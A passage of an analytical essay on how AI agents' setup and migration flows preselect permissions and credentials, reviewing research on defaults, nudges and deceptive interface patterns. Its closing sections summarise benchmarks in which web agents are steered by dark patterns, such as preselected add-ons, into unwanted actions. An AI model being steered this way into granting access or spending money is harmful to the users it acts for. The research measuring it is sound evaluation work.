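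Continuity also helps her, because otherwise she would have to answer the same ten questions again and might pay less attention the second time. But a permission may have been sensible only because of the checks around it. Anthropic accounts for this even within a single product. When a user switches Claude Code from manual approval to auto mode, it drops saved rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code, including blanket access to the command line. Many users had created such rules for convenience while they were approving actions themselves. If the rules stayed in force, the most dangerous commands would bypass the automated reviewer.

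According to Nous Research, when a user moves from Claude Code to Hermes, Hermes adds the commands they had allowed to its own allowlist and the commands they had forbidden to its list of prohibitions. It reports rules about other tools, such as reading files or fetching web pages, but doesn't import them. A user who had barred Claude Code from a folder of tax records would therefore have to set up that protection again in Hermes.

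After importing from Claude Code, Codex or Cursor into Hermes, users can run a command that pulls in later changes without any prompts, and they can schedule it daily. A command they allow in Claude Code on Tuesday could then run in Hermes on Wednesday without a new approval prompt. The import merges lists instead of replacing them, so a permission withdrawn in Claude Code would presumably stay in Hermes. Users have to start or schedule the updates themselves, and they can preview them.

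### Who receives the keys?

An API key lets a program use a paid service in the user's name, so an agent that holds one can spend the user's money. A messaging token lets an agent control the user's bot. In spring 2026, both projects changed how they import these credentials, in opposite directions.

teknium1 added the Hermes import command on 12 March 2026 in *feat: add 'hermes claw migrate' command + migration docs*. At that point, a full import included keys, and users who wanted to leave them out had to choose the smaller preset. The help text in *hermes claw* (2026), saved on 18 April, still listed a "full migration" with no separate option for secrets. By 9 May, users had to request secrets explicitly, even with the full preset. According to the note accompanying the change, Hermes was following OpenClaw's practice of importing everything else first and secrets only on request.

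A copy of OpenClaw's *Migrating from Hermes* stored on 7 May 2026 stated that "Secrets are never imported by default", and OpenClaw's command reference from the same month listed the option to import them as off by default. By 11 June, OpenClaw's guide described a question about importing credentials with "yes" already selected, as the current guide does. Within about five weeks of Hermes adopting the rule against importing secrets by default, OpenClaw had relaxed it for people who answer the on-screen questions. Unattended imports still need an explicit option.

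OpenClaw also expanded the list of keys an import can include, from nine in May to 44 now. Imports can now include saved sign-ins to some services, which OpenClaw previously set aside for the user to review. These sign-ins depend on refresh tokens, and OpenClaw warns users not to let both agents keep using the same token.

Hermes's rule has an exception during first-time setup, where most newcomers would encounter it. Someone who types the import command has to add the option "--migrate-secrets" to import keys. If someone answers yes to "Import your setup from OpenClaw?" during first-time setup, the setup program adds that option for them. They still see the preview and have to confirm it, but a "yes" to importing a "setup" covers memories, approval rules and keys. A newcomer who wanted the memories without the keys would apparently have to decline and run the command by hand. OpenClaw preselects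 the answer but asks about credentials separately, so users have an obvious place to say no. The next section discusses how much a preselected answer matters.

Users may also be following old instructions. In June 2026, *Leaving OpenClaw*, a third-party guide, still listed API keys as part of the default import. Its sample output is dated 23 April, before the change appeared in the May copy. A reader who followed the guide would have found fewer keys in Hermes than they expected. A reader who relied on OpenClaw's May promise in June and pressed Enter at the new question would have handed over keys they expected to withhold.

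Hermes's official list of supported keys and tokens has ten entries, and Nous Research says the import never copies keys outside it. But if a user included secrets, part of the July code went through every model provider in OpenClaw's configuration and copied any key it found there.

Neither import removes anything from the old agent. Hermes leaves OpenClaw's folder unchanged, and its optional cleanup command only renames the folder, so the old copies of the keys stay on the disk. To be sure the old agent is cut off, the user has to revoke the keys at the services that issued them and create new ones.

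### What OpenClaw refuses to load

OpenClaw copies some of what it finds in a Hermes installation into a folder for the user to review but doesn't load it. This includes plugins, past sessions, scheduled jobs, tokens for tool servers, records of paired devices and several databases. OpenClaw's stated reason is that "formats and trust assumptions can drift between systems".

Suppose a user scheduled a job in Hermes to delete old downloads every night, knowing that Hermes would block anything dangerous while no one was there to approve it. If the user moves that job to another agent, the instruction stays the same, but the new agent might not have the check the user relied on.

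OpenClaw applies the same caution to some restrictions it can't interpret. A Hermes user can exclude tools on a tool server by giving a pattern for their names. If OpenClaw doesn't support the pattern, it imports the server switched off, and the user has to replace the filter before turning the server on. OpenClaw also doesn't copy broad allowlists from Claude Code, and lists those permissions in a report instead.

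OpenClaw is less careful with imports from Codex. The user sees a checklist of plugins, such as one for Google Calendar, and those that aren't already set up in OpenClaw start ticked. For the plugins the user keeps, OpenClaw sets "allow_destructive_actions" to "true". The checklist offers plugins by name, so a user who leaves Google Calendar ticked may intend to let the agent read appointments but not delete them. As safeguards, the plugins work only in sessions that use Codex's own software, and any that need a new sign-in stay disabled until the user provides it.

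Hermes leaves scheduled work inactive too. It archives OpenClaw's scheduled jobs and asks users to recreate them. Routines from another agent, Grok Bot, arrive paused, mainly so that the same job doesn't run twice while the original is still active. Either way, the user has to decide again before the new agent runs recurring jobs on its own.

### Memories, browsers and moves the vendor starts

Grok Bot keeps its users' data in the cloud and has no export button, so a user moving to Hermes requests the data by pasting a prepared message into the chat. The bot writes its role, routines, skills and memories of the user to a file, which the user downloads and imports into Hermes. Hermes refuses a file with entries that look like credentials. This takes more effort than ticking a box, but the user can read the file before importing it. OpenClaw's memory import is also narrow. When a user imports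 only memories from Hermes, OpenClaw places two files in a separate folder that the agent can search and leaves the existing memory unchanged.

Some memory transfers continue after the first import. Nous Research compares its update command to a ChatGPT Work setting that imports changes automatically. It describes the setting as a background service and its own update as a command that the user runs and can inspect.

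A browser can give a new agent more power than a memory file can, because the browser may already be signed in to the user's accounts. Hermes copies the address that OpenClaw uses to control a running browser. If that browser is signed in to a shop or a bank, the new agent may be able to use the account too. Browsers with built-in agents can gain similar access. When OpenAI launched its ChatGPT Atlas browser in October 2025, new users could import their bookmarks, saved passwords and browsing history from another browser. The import was optional and already familiar to people who had changed browsers before, but in Atlas an agent could now work in the same window.

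Sometimes the vendor, rather than the user, decides on the move. In March 2025 Google announced that it would replace Google Assistant with Gemini on most phones, and it later extended the schedule into 2026. Users could postpone the change only temporarily. In July 2025 Google also let Gemini work with the Phone, Messages and WhatsApp apps on Android even for people who had switched off Gemini's activity history. They could then use Gemini to place a call or send a message without letting Google keep that history, but those who didn't want the connection had to find the setting and turn it off. In early 2026 Amazon automatically moved Prime members in the United States to Alexa+, though they could switch back with a spoken command.

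When Nous Research moved Hermes's import tools out of the main program and into a plugin, it made updates install the plugin automatically for people who had set up ongoing imports. Users can remove the plugin, and later updates don't reinstall it.

When a vendor moves users to a new agent, it may not show them a screen to accept, which is a problem for the thesis that people grant power by accepting what a screen proposes. If someone linked their accounts to an assistant years ago and the vendor then replaces it with a more capable agent, the user last made a decision at setup, and that decision was about a different product.

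## How strongly do defaults steer choices?

A default is the option that takes effect if the user changes nothing. A Columbia Business School article about organ donation gives the example of accepting defaults by clicking "next" through a quick software installation. The Hermes import list starts with every detected agent ticked, and ChatGPT starts at "Allow low-risk actions". How far such settings reflect users' decisions depends on how many users would have chosen them if they weren't the default. Researchers have studied how defaults affect choices about pensions, insurance, organ donation and consent to email.

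### Pensions, insurance and organ donors

In the best-known pension study, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) compared employees who had to sign up for a retirement savings plan with employees whose company enrolled them unless they objected. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) puts the difference in participation at 50%.

The effect on savings was much smaller. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2001) found in *For Better or for Worse* that automatic enrolment sharply reduced the share of employees who saved nothing, but the default contribution was low and the default fund was cautious. On average, the gain from higher participation and the loss from these settings roughly cancelled out. Automatic enrolment bundled joining with a default for how much to save. An agent's connection screen can bundle settings in the same way, because a user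 who agrees to connect a mailbox also gets the vendor's default approval level.

Defaults can matter even when the choice costs people hundreds of dollars. Drivers in New Jersey once got a cheaper insurance policy by default, with a limited right to sue after an accident, and could pay more for the full right. Drivers in Pennsylvania got the full right by default and could give it up for a lower premium. About 20% of New Jersey drivers had the full right, compared with 75% in Pennsylvania. This wasn't a randomized experiment, so other differences between the states may explain part of the gap.

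Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein used random assignment in their 2003 study of organ donation. They asked people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state and had to confirm or change their donor status. 42% agreed to be donors when the default was not to donate, compared with 82% when the default was to donate. In a third group, which had to choose with nothing preselected, 79% agreed.

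Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries and found an even wider gap. Consent rates were in the high nineties in most countries that presume consent, and far lower where people have to register. But people who have never objected may not know they could, and recorded consent does not guarantee a transplant. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of the evidence, treats presumed consent as one factor among many and stresses investment in hospitals' capacity to recover organs. Presumed consent may also have side effects. *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, which covers four preregistered studies, presents evidence that people see the supply of organs as more sufficient under presumed consent, which can make them less willing to become living donors.

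In *Defaults versus framing*, Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023) only partly reproduced the online experiment's result. They tested 1,920 Americans and fixed their analysis plan in advance. This time 62.5% agreed when they had to opt in and 73.5% when they had to opt out, so the gap fell from 40 percentage points to 11. With nothing preselected, 69.7% agreed.

### A tick box on a website

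The closest experiment to a setup screen comes from *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (Johnson, Bellman and Lohse, 2002), which asked people who had just completed an online health survey whether the researchers could contact them about more surveys. In the first of its two experiments, with 277 participants, 48% agreed by ticking an empty box labeled "Notify me about more health surveys". When the empty box was labeled "Do NOT notify me", 96% agreed by leaving it empty.

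That contrast overstates the effect of the default, because the wording also changed. When both versions said "Notify me", agreement rose from 48% with an empty box to 74% with a ticked one.

The second experiment, with 235 participants, replaced the box with "Yes" and "No" buttons, which allowed an active choice with neither button selected in advance. Chandrashekar and colleagues later repeated this experiment too. The table shows the percentage who agreed to be contacted.

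| Preselected outcome | 2002, "Notify me" | 2002, "Do NOT notify me" | 2023, "Notify me" | 2023, "Do NOT notify me" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | 59.9 | 44.2 | 88.6 | 33.6 |
| None (active choice) | 88.5 | 70.8 | 93.4 | 25.3 |
| Contact | 89.2 | 76.9 | 93.1 | 27.6 |

In a 2002 study by Johnson and colleagues, about 30 percentage points more people agreed to be contacted when "yes" was preselected than when "no" was, under either wording of the question. Nearly all of that difference came from the preselected "no" lowering agreement. Preselecting "yes" produced only slightly more agreement than making people choose for themselves. This weakens the claim that people grant power by accepting whatever is preselected, since most of those who accepted the preselected "yes" would apparently have agreed anyway. Johnson and colleagues warn against generalising, because their participants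 had just volunteered for one survey and were well disposed to more. People who have just chosen to install an agent are probably well disposed to it too.

In 2023 the default made no difference overall, with 60.5% agreeing to more surveys under one default and 61.1% under the other. The wording mattered far more, since almost everyone agreed under one version but only 29% did when agreeing meant answering "No" to "Do NOT notify me". Some participants may have misread that question. They came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay, so it would be odd if so few wanted more work. If many did misread it, that half of the experiment is weak evidence about defaults. In the other half, the default added between four and five points.

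This makes the failed replication less damaging than it first looks, but it doesn't confirm the original 30-point difference, which came from groups of about 39 people each. Chandrashekar and colleagues also asked some participants whether they wanted information about organ donation. When they had to opt out, 50% agreed, compared with 37% when they had to opt in.

### The average effect, and whether to believe it

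Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons of opt-in and opt-out defaults, with 73,675 participants. On average, the default moved choices by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). A standard deviation measures how widely people spread around the average. In the 38 comparisons with a yes-or-no outcome, preselecting an option raised its uptake by 27 percentage points.

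The results varied widely around this average. Forty-six of the 58 comparisons showed a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect, and in two the default backfired. Chance accounts for only about 2% of the variation. Effects were larger for consumer purchases and smaller for environmental choices, but most of the differences remain unexplained. Jachimowicz and colleagues compared only opt-in with opt-out, so their average doesn't measure how many more permissions people grant with a pre-ticked box than when they have to make an active choice.

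Averages of this kind are too high if researchers publish their successes but not their failures. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for this and found, if anything, a shortage of studies with large effects. Correcting for the apparent shortage raised the average to 0.80. But they advise caution, because such tests can mislead when studies differ as much as these do.

A larger dispute concerns nudges, which change how a choice is presented without changing the options or their costs. Defaults are one type. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects from 212 publications in 2022 and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and got 0.04. Their correction for publication bias cut the average from 0.58 to 0.12 for nudges that change the structure of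 a decision, the group that includes defaults, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. They call the evidence on that group undecided. A second reply, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022), reached the conclusion stated in its title.

The blog Data Colada objects that neither the original average nor the corrected one means much, because the studies have so little in common. In one, the "nudge" was serving larger portions in a cafeteria, and people ate more. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the corrected averages assume true effects follow a bell curve. If the curve's centre is near zero, about half of all nudges must backfire. Yet 91% of the published estimates are positive, so the model implies that researchers hid a great many failures. They may have, but it is also possible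 that most nudges do a little and a few do a lot, and the data can't distinguish the two explanations.

Replication Index adds that nudges with a positive true effect still average between 0.26 and 0.44 in the corrected models. This doesn't show that nudges usually work, because an average of only the positive effects would be above zero even if nudges backfired as often as they worked.

Government trials avoid the problem of hidden failures. For *RCTs to Scale* (2020), DellaVigna and Linos obtained the records of every trial run by two American "nudge units" and analysed 126 of the trials, covering more than 23 million people. The average nudge raised uptake by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. In the 2022 published version, they attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication. The analysis leaves out defaults, although people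 sometimes cite its figures as proof that defaults are weak. Only one trial had changed a default, and DellaVigna and Linos excluded it to keep the rest comparable. They expect defaults to have larger effects than the letters and reminders they studied.

Newer work mostly confirms that the average effects are fragile. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, found that the average effect in their field largely disappeared after a similar correction. The review article *Emotion Beyond Bias* describes a synthesis of fourteen earlier meta-analyses covering 1,638 studies. The pooled effect was 0.27 standard deviations, but it fell to almost nothing under one correction for small studies' tendency to report large effects. Nudges that change the structure of a decision, including defaults, had the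 largest effect before correction, at 0.40.

The 2023 replication tested defaults directly in a large sample, which makes it better evidence on defaults than any average of assorted nudges. Its effects ranged from zero to about 13 points, so 27 points looks high for a setting that the user can see and change with one click.

### Why people stay with a default

Researchers have proposed three explanations for why people keep defaults: changing a default takes effort, the default seems to imply a recommendation, and people feel a loss when they give up what they take to be theirs. More than one can apply to the same screen.

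If defaults work because changing them takes effort, a setting two menus deep should keep more users on the default than a box on the same screen, and a question that everyone must answer should remove the effect. Effort can't be the whole explanation, because participants in the organ donation experiment could change their status with one click and the default still mattered. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how strongly each study's design drew on each explanation, and designs that relied more on ease did not have larger effects. But few of the studies varied the effort by much. Chile, by contrast, moved from letting people opt out of organ donation with a tick to requiring a notarised statement. Agent setup flows also vary a good deal in how much effort refusing takes. Where it takes extra steps, as with ChatGPT's Google permissions and Meta's use of Muse queries,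 effort probably matters more than the pooled studies suggest.

People may also take a default as advice. If they do, its effect should depend on who set it, and earlier research cited by Jachimowicz and colleagues did find weaker effects among people who distrusted the designer. On a setup screen, the word "Recommended" should strengthen the default, and news of a privacy scandal should weaken it. People new to agents would probably follow the vendor most closely, since they can't judge for themselves which actions are low-risk. The 2002 experiments don't support that last prediction, because people with more education or more years online responded to the default just as others did. But the samples may have been too small to detect a modest difference.

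The third explanation is based on the finding that people judge options against a reference point and mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. A user who removes permissions from a full list should therefore end up granting more than a user who adds them to an empty list. The effect should be strongest in migration, because "Import your setup" refers to something the user already has, and declining feels like giving it up. All three explanations apply to OpenClaw's preselected "yes" to importing credentials, which also saves a keystroke and looks like advice.

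In the pooled studies, defaults had larger effects when coders thought the default implied a recommendation or represented the status quo. The status quo result weakened under an alternative statistical method, and all the coders' ratings were rough guesses about what participants were thinking.

Why users keep a default affects whether we can say they decided on it. Users who keep a setting because they trust the vendor's judgement have made a decision of a kind, even if they could not describe the setting, but those who keep it because the alternative was three screens away have not made one.

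### From standard deviations to acceptance rates

To see what 0.68 standard deviations could mean for a setup screen, suppose that users' willingness to switch on automatic approval follows a bell curve and that everyone above a fixed threshold accepts. Suppose also that preselecting the option raises everyone's willingness by the same amount, and that the average effect across pensions, organ donation and other areas applies to agents. The last two assumptions are the most doubtful.

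If 20% of users would opt in, the threshold for accepting lies 0.84 standard deviations above the average user. Preselecting the option moves everyone up by 0.68 standard deviations, so the users who started at least 0.16 above the average, about 44% of the total, now accept. If 50% would have opted in, the same shift raises acceptance to about 75%. The table repeats the calculation for smaller effects and for a more popular option.

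| Assumed effect, in standard deviations | If 20% would opt in | If 50% would opt in | If 90% would opt in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (Maier and colleagues, structural nudges, corrected) | 24% | 55% | 92% |
| 0.40 (synthesis in *Emotion Beyond Bias*, structural nudges, uncorrected) | 33% | 66% | 95% |
| 0.68 (Jachimowicz and colleagues, defaults) | 44% | 75% | 98% |

We used the bell curve for convenience. Jachimowicz and colleagues converted yes-or-no results into standard deviations with a different formula, based on the arcsine function. Applied in reverse, their formula raises 20% to about 52% and 50% to about 81%. Adding their average gain of 27 percentage points directly gives 47% and 77%, which are between the bell-curve and arcsine results.

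Suppose 1,000 new users each have an agent that performs 1,200 actions a month, as Nora's does, and 20% of these users would have switched on automatic approval themselves. At the 0.68 effect, preselecting it adds about 240 people, who together stop answering requests for nearly 290,000 actions a month. At the 0.12 effect, it adds fewer than 40 people, but they still stop answering requests for more than 40,000 actions a month.

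### How agents differ from pensions and donor cards

People install an agent because they want it to do something, so most would connect their mailbox to an email assistant whatever the screen preselected. The default can therefore have little effect on that choice, as the last column of the table shows. *Emotion Beyond Bias* cites research in which a nudge's effect depended on whether people already wanted the option. Defaults should have more influence over settings that don't affect the user's first task, such as whether the agent stores memories from connected accounts.

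It is also harder for users to see what they are agreeing to when they set an agent's permissions. A person who agrees to donate organs knows roughly what that means, but the meaning of "Allow low-risk actions" depends on how a vendor classifies actions, which the user can't inspect. Johnson and colleagues argue that people without a settled view construct an answer on the spot, and that how the question is posed then influences them more. By this argument, defaults could have larger effects on agent permissions than on organ donation.

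After setup, users may abandon restrictive defaults sooner than permissive ones. Each approval request reminds the user that a restrictive default is in place, and someone tired of the requests has a reason to loosen it. A permissive default comes with no such reminder, so the user may not think about it until something goes wrong. *From self-interest to collective action* offers a loose parallel. Participants in this experiment repeatedly decided how much to take from a shared resource, and a default that suggested taking a lot influenced them for longer than one that suggested restraint. Both effects disappeared as soon as participants had to choose without a default. An agent's saved setting, however, stays in force until the user or the vendor changes it.

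Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly assigns new users of an agent to different setup defaults. The closest study is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), in which participants supervised an assistant through 18 actions in a simulated day of email, calendar and travel plans. One group allowed or denied each action, another let the assistant ask only when it was unsure, and a third wrote standing rules beforehand. The study compares ways of approving actions but doesn't test the effect of a box already ticked on the first screen. Vendors could easily test this on their own users, and some may have done so privately.

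## How much do manipulative interfaces add?

In most of the experiments on defaults, people could change the preselected option with one click. A company can also make the alternative hard to find, or word it so that people feel foolish for choosing it. The designer Harry Brignull named such tricks "dark patterns" in 2010 and now calls them "deceptive patterns" (Baroni, Puska and Pereira, 2026, *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon*). When a setup flow uses them, the resulting settings are an even less reliable guide to what users want.

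### Six designs that fit a setup flow

Researchers sort these designs in several ways. *Cookiescanner* (2023), a paper about a tool that checks websites' cookie notices, summarises a scheme by Gray and colleagues with five strategies: nagging, obstruction, sneaking, interface interference (highlighting some elements and hiding others) and forced action (making people do one thing before they can do another).

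At least six designs from this literature apply to an agent's setup flow. The documented screens in the table come from products described earlier, and the illustrations are invented. Each documented screen has the same form as one of the designs, but that doesn't prove that anyone meant to trick users.

| Design | How it works | A screen in an agent's setup | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preselection | An option takes effect unless the user changes it | OpenClaw's question about importing credentials starts on "yes" | Documented |
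| Hidden or delayed refusal | The user can accept on the first screen but refuse only on a later one | A large "Connect Gmail" button sits above a small "Other options" link, which leads to "Continue without mail" | Illustration |
| Bundled permissions | The user must take several permissions together or none | ChatGPT's Google connection fails if the user leaves out one permission | Documented |
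| Repeated asking | The question returns until the user agrees | "Can I read your contacts?" appears every morning with the answers "Yes" and "Not now" | Illustration |
| Shaming wording | The refusal makes the user look foolish | "No thanks, I'll keep doing everything by hand" | Illustration |
| Easy granting, hard revocation | Giving access is quick, but ending it is slow or impossible | Claude Cowork, in June 2026, let users grant access to a folder but not withdraw it in the app | Documented |

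Revocation can be hard simply because it is tedious. Baroni and colleagues show a settings page on which the user has to press 32 buttons to turn off all notifications.

Repeated asking works because the user has to refuse every time, but a single acceptance lasts until she revokes it. Suppose Nora's agent offers "always allow" on the approval card for each of its 120 consequential actions a month, and she has a 1% chance of pressing it on any one card. If her choices are independent, the chance that she presses it at least once in the month is 1 − 0.99^120, or about 70%. The effect on real users is hard to test. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026), a set of web tasks for measuring how people and agents respond to dark patterns, leaves out nagging because nagging has no definable form on the screen.

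### Facebook, Google and Windows in 2018

In *Deceived by Design* (2018), the Norwegian Consumer Council looked for manipulative designs in the setup and privacy flows that Facebook, Google and Windows 10 showed users in spring 2018, when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. Facebook and Google had preselected the settings that shared more data, and choosing the more private ones took longer. Facebook also warned people that if they kept face recognition off, it couldn't use the technology to spot a stranger impersonating them with their photo. The council had similar but milder complaints about Windows 10. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) recommends the council's report as an overview.

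An agent's setup flow is much like these screens. The user wants to get to the product, the company wants broad access, and the user may never see the settings again. But the council only inspected the screens and had no comparison group, so we can't tell from its report how many people shared more than they would have on a neutral screen.

### What the experiments found

For *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, published in a law journal in 2021, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2019) told a representative sample of American consumers that they had been automatically enrolled in an identity theft protection plan, then varied what they had to do to decline it. About 11% of the comparison group, who could decline easily, kept the plan, compared with 26% of those who faced a mild dark pattern and 42% of those who faced an aggressive one. Since all three groups were told they were already enrolled, the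 differences come from the obstacles, not the default.

The mild design therefore added about 15 percentage points and the aggressive one about 31, slightly more than the 27-point average for defaults in the pooled studies. According to a summary of Luguri and Strahilevitz on Brignull's website, the plan's price made little difference once a dark pattern was present, and the most effective designs were hidden information, trick questions and obstruction. Guo and colleagues add that people with less education were more susceptible in that experiment.

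Few people wanted the identity theft plan, so the result is a poor guide to connections most users want anyway, such as an email assistant's link to the mailbox. Extras such as letting the vendor train its models on the user's mail are more like the plan. If users responded to them the same way, about 150 more of every 1,000 new users would accept under a mild design, and about 300 more under an aggressive one.

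Nouwens and colleagues tested the hidden refusal separately. They gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that showed a cookie notice on every fourth page they visited. Each person saw eight designs, four times each. When the first screen had an "accept all" button but no "reject all" button, consent rose by 22 to 23 percentage points. People could still refuse by pressing "more options", but about 93% of their interactions with the notices never went beyond the first screen.

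Listing purposes or companies separately on the first screen lowered consent by 8 to 20 percentage points. This suggests that people accept more permissions when they are bundled, as ChatGPT does with Google's, than when they are listed separately. However, people selected particular purposes or companies to consent to in only 17 of the 1,280 answers. The sample was small, young and mostly students, and the participants were paid, but they saw the notices repeatedly during their own browsing, as people do in real life.

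These designs were also common. Nouwens and colleagues checked 680 popular British websites that used the five leading suppliers of consent notices. Half had no "reject all" button, and 56% had pre-ticked optional boxes. Only 12.6% made refusing everything as easy as accepting everything.

The most dramatic result comes from *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019), which reports three experiments on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website. In the second, more than 36,000 visitors each saw one of nine consent notices. Some notices had a box for each purpose, such as analytics or marketing, which started either empty or ticked. According to Nouwens and colleagues, ticking the boxes in advance raised acceptance from 0.16% to 83.55%. *(Un)informed Consent* itself reports that under 0.1% of visitors allowed every purpose when the boxes started empty, presumably because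 it counted a different group of visitors, but the conclusion is the same.

That effect is much larger than the effect of any default in the previous section, probably because the visitors weren't really deciding. Before the study, about 85% of the site's visitors left within ten seconds, and people who wanted the notice gone could press "Submit" whether or not the boxes were ticked. In a follow-up survey, which only 110 people answered, a common reason for consenting was the belief that the website wouldn't open otherwise. Someone setting up an agent has more at stake when choosing whether to connect a mailbox, but by the fourth screen of memory and data settings, they may be clicking through much as Utz's visitors did.

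Shaming seems to add much less. Guo and colleagues inserted common dark patterns into 55 live websites and watched 29 people shop there without telling them what the study was about. The participants resisted shaming wording 85% of the time and were never fooled by a brightly coloured "accept" button next to a plainer refusal. But they avoided preselected options only 44% of the time, and confusing wording 47%. Several said they dismissed such screens by reflex, without reading them. That reflex protects people from pop-ups, which they habitually close, but not from a box that is already ticked. These participants had a median age of 25 and all shopped online every week, so other people may well do worse.

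On this evidence, a refusal button labelled "No thanks, I'll keep doing everything by hand" is irritating but fairly harmless. Users are more likely to grant permissions unintentionally when there is no refusal button or a box is already ticked.

### Is a preselected option manipulative in itself?

Guo and colleagues count preselection as a dark pattern when the option benefits the platform and the user hasn't explicitly agreed to it. The experiment by Utz and colleagues gives another reason to object to preselection. Hardly anyone ticked the boxes on their own, so pre-ticking must have produced nearly all of the consent. Under EU law, a pre-ticked box also doesn't count as valid consent to data processing.

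However, every form needs some initial state. Baroni and colleagues describe "Good Defaults" as an ordinary design technique that fills in a form with the values most users would enter anyway. They distinguish deceptive designs from bad ones by the designer's intention, and *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) also includes intent to deceive in its definition. On this view, a pre-ticked box is manipulative only if someone uses it to mislead.

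Suppose an agent's setup screen has two boxes ticked by default, "Use my phone's time zone" and "Use my email to improve our models". Nearly everyone would choose the first, and the vendor gains nothing by tricking the few who wouldn't. The vendor does gain from the second, and few people would tick it themselves if they feel about it as they do about marketing cookies.

By the earlier bell-curve estimates, if 90% of users would choose a preselected option themselves, about one in twelve of those who end up with it wouldn't have chosen it. If only 20% would choose it themselves, that share rises to more than half.

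But a default can have a large effect without being manipulative. Suppose a vendor preselects "Ask me before sending any email", which only 20% of users would choose themselves. The effect is just as large, yet the vendor gains little and the user loses only a few seconds per email. A default that benefits the vendor isn't necessarily manipulative either. An agent that people install to manage their calendars may start with calendar access switched on, which suits the vendor and almost every user.

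The two criteria work better together. A preselected option is manipulative if it benefits the vendor and most of the people it affects would refuse it if asked with nothing preselected. This test leaves out intent because outsiders can rarely establish it. A vendor could check the second condition by asking some new users with nothing preselected and counting how many refuse.

Public information isn't enough to tell whether ChatGPT's "Allow low-risk actions" default is manipulative. OpenAI presumably benefits if its agent interrupts people less, but many users want fewer interruptions too, as the complaint about Notion prompts showed. Settling the question would require figures on what users choose when no option is preselected.

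### When an agent clicks "Continue"

Suppose Nora tells her old agent to install a new one and bring her things across. The old agent reaches the question about importing credentials, finds "yes" already selected and presses Enter, and no person has read the screen.

Cuvin and colleagues tested how well agents cope with manipulative pages in December 2025. They generated 600 web tasks, each with a dark pattern that the agent could avoid, and collected 100 more from real websites. On the generated tasks, the dark patterns steered the six agents into the unwanted action in 60% to 79% of attempts, averaging 71%. For 200 people who did tasks from the same collection without any warning, the average on the generated tasks was 31%. When the researchers removed the dark patterns, the agents completed almost every task and never took the unwanted action, so the dark patterns were responsible.

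Sneaking, which includes preselected extras that the user must remove, is the category closest to a pre-ticked setup screen. It worked on agents about 70% of the time on average and on people 55% of the time, so the gap was much smaller. The gap was widest for social proof, such as claims that a product is popular, which steered people only 18% of the time.

Those figures are now dated, because the agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025, none newer than GPT-5. They also conflict with other results from the same generation of models. In tests by Guo and colleagues, five agents avoided dark patterns 62% to 68% of the time and people did so 67.5% of the time. The overall difference was not statistically detectable, but with only 29 people in the sample, a moderate difference could have gone undetected. Agents avoided preselected options 13% to 37% of the time, compared with 44% for people.

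People did about equally well in both studies, so the disagreement is about the agents. One likely reason is that the studies used different test material. Cuvin and colleagues had a model write the pages and used an agent's first attempt to make the trick harder, while Guo and colleagues inserted familiar designs into ordinary shops.

Newer results come from TrickyArena, a set of test websites that includes a shop that adds a warranty to the basket. In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that a single dark pattern on these websites succeeded against six agents 41% of the time on average. In *Before Acting, Change the State*, Yang, Cheng and Xie (2026) later used the same websites to test an agent running on GPT-5.6-Luna, a model from July 2026.

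| Test | Newest model named | Steered agents | Steered people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuvin and colleagues, generated tasks | GPT-5 | 60–79% | 31% |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-5 | 32–38% | 32.5% |
| Ersoy and colleagues, one dark pattern | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41% | Not compared |
| Yang and colleagues, one dark pattern | GPT-5.6-Luna | 29.5% | Not compared |
| Yang and colleagues, several dark patterns | GPT-5.6-Luna | 54.4% | Not compared |

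The drop from 41% to 29.5% is only rough evidence of progress, because the two teams used different agents. When a page combined several dark patterns, at least one still worked more than half the time.

Researchers also disagree about whether more capable models resist manipulation better. Cuvin and colleagues found that they were more susceptible, with 74% of the designs working on the largest of four Qwen models and 39% on the smallest. But the smallest completed only 12% of its tasks, so it may often have failed before it reached the manipulative design. Letting Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reason for longer also made it easier to steer. In one task it closed an urgent pop-up for an air fryer but later treated the pop-up as a sign that the product was good.

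Results for the 2026 models in *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) suggest the opposite. The study gave agents requests with exactly one best product in nine imitation marketplaces. The marketplaces contained no false claims but used sponsored listings, late price disclosure, preselected add-ons and other sales techniques. With all of these switched on, agents from five model families bought the best product 17.3% of the time, down from 78.6%. In the general shop, GPT-5 never found it at a low reasoning setting, while GPT-5.6-Sol found it 52% of the time at a low setting and 90% at a high one.

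Newer models and longer reasoning seem to help, at least in a small shop. But when Li and colleagues enlarged the catalogue to 2,112 products, the same model at the high setting dropped from 90% to zero. In the smaller shop, preselected add-ons and bundles alone lowered Sol's result by ten percentage points at the low setting, far less than sponsored listings did.

Agents have also improved more against some manipulative designs than others. Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) report in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* that GPT-5.1 largely ignored pop-ups and banners but still paid when the shop had inflated the total, even when it had been told to check the total.

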